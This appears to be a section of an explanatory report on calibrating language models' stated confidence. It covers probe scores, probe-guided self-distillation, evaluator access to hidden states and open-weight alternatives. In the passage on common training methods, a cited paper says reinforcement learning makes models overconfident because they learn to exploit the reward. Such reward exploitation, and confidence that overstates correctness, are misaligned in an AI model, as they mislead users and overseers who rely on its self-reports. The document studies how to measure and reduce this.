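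### A score with each answer

The simplest remedy is for the developer to run a probe and return its score with each reply. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) reports that Google already runs probes on Gemini to detect misuse, so a probe can work on a deployed commercial model. A single score reveals far less than the thousands of numbers in a hidden state, so most of the reasons for withholding hidden states don't apply to it.

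No developer of a closed model appears to return a probability of correctness. The nearest case is an uncertainty adapter for an open-weight model, described in IBM's *Granite 3.2 8B Instruct* model card. The adapter's score predicts whether the model's answer is correct. IBM calibrated the adapter on questions about documents, but the score also reflects what the model learned in training, so it can be high even if the documents don't contain the answer. An application can use the score to hide doubtful answers. IBM warns that the adapter is not meant for answers from any other model.

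A customer can check such a score by grading some answers, without access to the probe or the hidden states. Suppose a developer exaggerates by adding 1 to the log-odds of every score, so that answers with a 0.6 probability of being correct get a score of 0.8. Of 100 answers with that score, about 60 will be right instead of 80, and chance alone rarely causes a gap of more than 8. Smaller exaggerations take more graded answers to detect, and one of 3 percentage points takes about 700 with similar scores. The customer should use private questions, because the developer may have trained the probe on public ones.

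The developer has mixed incentives, because accurate scores make the product more useful, but low scores draw attention to its failures, and a customer comparing two products may prefer the one that seems more certain. A contract could counter this with a penalty based on the Brier score. Suppose the developer pays (p − y)² dollars for each graded answer, where p is the reported probability that the answer is correct and y is 1 if it is correct and 0 if not. If the true probability is 0.6, the developer pays 0.24 dollars on average when it reports 0.6 and 0.33 dollars when it reports 0.9. Reporting the true probability minimizes the developer's costs, provided that high scores bring no other benefit. If each extra 0.1 of reported confidence earns the developer one cent in additional business, it does best by reporting 0.05 above the true probability.

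### Training the score into the stated confidence

A developer could also use the probe only during training, and teach the model to write the probe's score as its own confidence. Xi and colleagues did this with Qwen3-14B and Ministral-3-8B. They call the method probe-guided self-distillation, or Probe-SD, and it has five steps:

1. The model answers each TriviaQA training question 20 times. Each response contains its reasoning, an answer and a confidence from 1 to 100.
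2. The probe scores every response from the hidden state just before the answer.
3. A program replaces the stated confidence with the probe's score, including any confidence figure in the reasoning. In the York example, 85 becomes 66, and the wrong answer stays as it was.
4. Another language model, Gemma-4-31B-it, checks that the wording still fits the number. A response that says "definitely true" next to a confidence of 35 fails. For each question, the first response to get the top rating goes into the training set.
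5. The researchers fine-tune the base model, an earlier version without the later training in conversation and reasoning, on 10,000 of the edited responses. For Qwen3-14B, they give the tokens of the final score extra weight, since a long piece of reasoning would otherwise swamp them.

The finished model outputs its confidence as ordinary text, so the interface doesn't have to change. A variant called Probe-SD-Q replaces each response's score with the average probe score for all 20 responses to the question.

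The table gives the results for Qwen3-14B. The last three columns are averages over EntityQuestions, NQ-open and SimpleQA-Verified, which the researchers did not use in training.

| Source of the stated confidence | ECE, TriviaQA | ECE, other sets | AUROC, other sets | Brier score, other sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.178 | 0.542 | 0.715 | 0.468 |
| Original model after isotonic regression | 0.013 | 0.274 | 0.714 | 0.236 |
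| Fine-tuned on its own unedited confidence | 0.159 | 0.522 | 0.723 | 0.446 |
| Fine-tuned on agreement between samples | 0.063 | 0.236 | 0.753 | 0.222 |
| Fine-tuned on graded accuracy | 0.093 | 0.227 | 0.747 | 0.220 |
| ConfTuner | 0.048 | 0.125 | 0.815 | 0.136 |
| Probe-SD | 0.024 | 0.113 | 0.783 | 0.147 |
| Probe-SD-Q | 0.012 | 0.099 | 0.785 | 0.141 |

The improvement comes from editing the confidence numbers, not from fine-tuning itself. When Xi and colleagues left the original confidence in the training responses, the ECE on the other sets stayed at 0.522. Editing the numbers changed the model's accuracy by less than one percentage point. Ministral-3-8B improved similarly, with its ECE falling from 0.634 to 0.140 with Probe-SD and to 0.089 with Probe-SD-Q.

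Some of the probe's information is lost when it is converted to text. On the same three sets, the probe had an average ECE of 0.056 and AUROC of 0.815, compared with 0.113 and 0.783 for Probe-SD. The model also inherits the probe's weakness on very hard questions. On SimpleQA-Verified, Probe-SD-Q answered 7.7 percent of questions correctly and had a Brier score of 0.101, worse than the 0.071 it would have scored by giving every answer a 7.7 percent chance of being correct.

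### Why the probe's scores are good training targets

Xi and colleagues found that training a model to state its graded accuracy left it worse calibrated than training it to state a probe's score, even though graded accuracy seems the more natural target. If the model gets a question right in 12 of 20 attempts, it could learn to output 60. Graded accuracy also estimates the success rate better, with a typical error of 0.077 for ten samples, compared with 0.187 for the probe's average.

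To find out why, they trained two hybrids. One ranked the training responses by graded accuracy but used the probe's scores as values, and had an ECE of 0.233 on the other sets. The other ranked them by probe score but used the graded accuracies as values, and had an ECE of 0.145 on those sets. The order of the responses therefore mattered much more than the spread of the values.

The researchers think the fine-tuned model can learn to compute something like the probe's score for a new question because that score depends only on what the hidden state encodes. Graded accuracy also varies for reasons that the hidden state doesn't encode, and the model can only memorise that variation question by question. Consistent with this, the correlation between a model's stated confidence and its training targets was 0.920 for Probe-SD and 0.858 for graded accuracy. Most of the benefit was on questions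 that the models almost never answered correctly, where the average stated confidence was 22 percent for Probe-SD and 29 percent for the model trained on graded accuracy. The researchers tested this explanation only on Qwen3-14B and don't regard it as proven.

But a developer may not need a probe. ConfTuner, an earlier method that trains the final confidence number directly on correctness with a form of the Brier loss, had a better AUROC and Brier score than Probe-SD on the other sets, though its result comes from a single run. ConfTuner also doesn't train any confidence stated in the reasoning. Among responses that included one, 28 percent ended with a number more than 20 points away from it, compared with 0.1 percent for Probe-SD. Users of a model with hidden reasoning wouldn't see such contradictions.

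*Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) suggests that leaving wrong answers out of the training data can make the method fail. It used the agreement between Gemma 3 4B's samples as the training target. The preregistered plan excluded every question on which the model's most common answer was wrong. The remaining targets varied too little, and the method failed. Adding back the 893 questions with wrong answers made it work, but this change was not preregistered.

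### Larger models and other designs

Cacioli (2026), in *Making LLMs Say What They Know*, independently trained low-rank adapters on eight models of 7 to 72 billion parameters, using probe scores as targets for the models' stated confidence. Before training, average stated confidence was between about 95 and 99 percent. Afterwards, in models of up to 32 billion parameters, stated confidence recovered 91 to 115 percent of the probe's ability to separate correct from incorrect answers, so in some cases it ranked answers better than the probe did.

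The method was harder to apply at 70 billion parameters. Training in two stages closed 66 percent of the gap to the probe, but only when Cacioli read the probabilities of the confidence tokens instead of the number the model wrote. OpenAI's newest models don't return token probabilities, so the developer of such a model would have to read them itself. Leading closed models may be even larger, and neither study tested one.

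Cacioli also copied hidden states between runs to find where the confidence goes wrong. Copying them at the token where the model states its confidence transferred most of the change, but doing so in the middle of the question had no effect beyond chance. This suggests that the information was in the models but did not reach the stated number.

A developer could instead correct the model's stated confidence as the model writes it. In *Calibrating Overconfidence Without Sacrificing Confidence* (2026), the model gives an answer and then fills in a field for whether it is confident. Linear probes check the tokens between the two for signs that a confident answer is wrong. If they detect any, the method changes the model's computation, but only in layers above the one the probe reads. Changing lower layers would alter the probe's input and could make its score unreliable.

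Sometimes a developer needs the score before the model answers, for example to decide whether to look up documents first. Kale (2026), in *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models*, trained a probe on hidden states taken after the answer, then trained a second predictor to reproduce the probe's scores from hidden states taken before the answer. On factual questions, averaged over five open-weight models, a probe trained directly on the earlier hidden states had an AUROC of 0.696, the second predictor had 0.731, and the probe that read the later hidden states had 0.756. In mathematics, the second predictor improved on the directly trained probe only from 0.634 to 0.652.

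Kale reports that the second predictor, trained on 25 examples, beat a probe trained directly on 25 labels. But the first probe, which supplied the second predictor's targets, was trained on the full training set, so the whole method used many more than 25 labels. The developer would have to run the predictor on the hidden states for every question and return the result, as with any other probe, because future confidence distillation, despite its name, doesn't change the model's output.

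### Checking a model's stated confidence

Anyone with graded answers can test a stated confidence in the same way as a returned score. A user can also check for overconfidence without an answer key by asking the same question several times, averaging the stated confidence for each different answer, and adding up the averages. If the answers exclude one another, at most one can be right, so a total above 100 percent is a sign of overconfidence. Xi and colleagues found an average total of 229 percent for the original Qwen3-14B and 138 percent after Probe-SD. A low total is only weak evidence that the stated confidence is reliable, since a model could be equally unsure of everything.

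These tests can't catch every kind of error. Like the probe, the Probe-SD model was overconfident when it chose the same wrong answer to a multiple-choice question in every order of the options. Its average confidence in those answers was 69 percent. A customer would need graded answers to find these errors, and even then would have trouble telling them apart from right answers with similar scores.

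Calibration makes the model sound much less certain, so a developer may hesitate to adopt it while competitors' models still state high confidence. On the three question sets outside the training data, the original Qwen3-14B stated an average confidence of roughly 80 percent, judging by its accuracy and ECE. Probe-SD lowered this to about 38 percent. Both models answered about a quarter of the questions correctly.

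Common training methods also push towards overconfidence. *Know When You're Wrong* (2026) argues that supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example responses, gives well-calibrated token probabilities, while reinforcement learning makes models overconfident because they learn to exploit the reward. It proposes another round of supervised fine-tuning after reinforcement learning. Xi and colleagues had first tried reinforcement learning with a reward for calibration, but the average stated confidence stayed between 0.91 and 0.93 over 437 training steps. They did little to tune these runs, so a developer with more resources might succeed.

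Xi and colleagues' preferred recipe starts from the base model, which would discard much of a developer's later training. When they started from the finished Qwen3-14B instead, the ECE on the other sets was 0.135 rather than 0.113, and accuracy on factual questions did not change, whereas the preferred recipe raised it by two percentage points. A developer could probably accept that loss to keep the model's other abilities. Nobody has shown that the method works for long answers, where it is hard to label a whole response right or wrong.

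### Access for outside evaluators

A developer that doesn't want to release hidden states publicly could let selected evaluators use them under agreed conditions. The agreement would have to mention hidden states explicitly, because early access to a model, or to a version without its usual refusals, lets evaluators ask more questions but still gives them only text.

Evaluators with access to a closed model's hidden states could train a probe and a text-only calibrator on the same graded answers and compare how well they predict correctness. This comparison is missing for closed models. Unlike customers, evaluators could also check whether a score the developer already returns makes good use of the hidden states.

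The developer could keep the hidden states on its own servers and calculate the probe's weighted sum for evaluators, who would send the weights w and receive w·h for each hidden state h. This protects the hidden states only if the developer limits the number of requests. The weights (1, 0, 0, ...) return the first number in h, (0, 1, 0, ...) return the second, and 5,120 such requests would recover a complete hidden state from a model like Qwen3-14B. Evaluators also need many hidden states to train a probe, so the safest arrangement for the developer is to have them do all the work inside its systems and take away only the scores.

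Evaluators would need to confirm that the hidden states come from the model that customers use. If they receive the top hidden state h and the output matrix W, they can calculate Wh and check whether it gives the right token probabilities. For a middle layer, they would have to run all the layers above it. Running the whole model themselves on the developer's machines and comparing its answers with those from the public interface would be simpler. But the result would apply only to the version they tested.

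The public would have to trust the evaluators, and a developer that chooses and pays them may prefer lenient ones. Registering the test in advance would make it harder to drop an unwelcome result, as the failed experiment on Gemma 3 4B shows. Evaluators could also publish the questions, answers and scores afterwards so that others can check the grading and recalculate the ECE and AUROC, but the next test would then need new questions.

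### An open-weight model instead

A user who switches to an open-weight model can train the probe, choose the layer and test the scores without help from the developer. The user can also apply Probe-SD if the base model is available too. The developer's incentives no longer affect the score, because the user produces it. The main drawback is that the best open-weight model for the job may make more mistakes than the closed one.

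A better calibrator can make up for some of that difference by letting the user reject more of the wrong answers. The table compares three imaginary cases with 1,000 questions each. It assumes that scores follow normal distributions with equal spread, and that the user sets the cut-off so that the share of right answers rejected equals the share of wrong answers accepted.

| | Right answers | AUROC of calibrator | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Accepted answers that are right |
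|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closed model, text-only calibrator | 800 | 0.83 | 600 | 50 | 92% |
| Open-weight model, slightly better calibrator | 765 | 0.87 | 602 | 50 | 92% |
| Open-weight model, much better calibrator | 700 | 0.93 | 595 | 45 | 93% |

An AUROC advantage of 0.10 makes up for getting 10 percentage points fewer questions right. But the measured advantages of using a model's own hidden states are smaller. The largest average advantage over a reader model in Liu and colleagues' experiments was about 0.04, which would make up for only 3.5 points. The advantage could be larger for reasoning models, but nobody has measured it. On present evidence, access to hidden states is a good reason to choose an open-weight model only if it is about as accurate as the closed model on the user's own questions. Testing both models on 1,000 graded questions measures the difference in accuracy to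 within about 4 points.

The user can also combine an open-weight model with the closed one. The open-weight model answers first, a probe on its hidden states scores the answer, and only questions with low scores go to the closed model. The user still needs a text-only calibrator for the closed model's answers, which are to the hardest questions.
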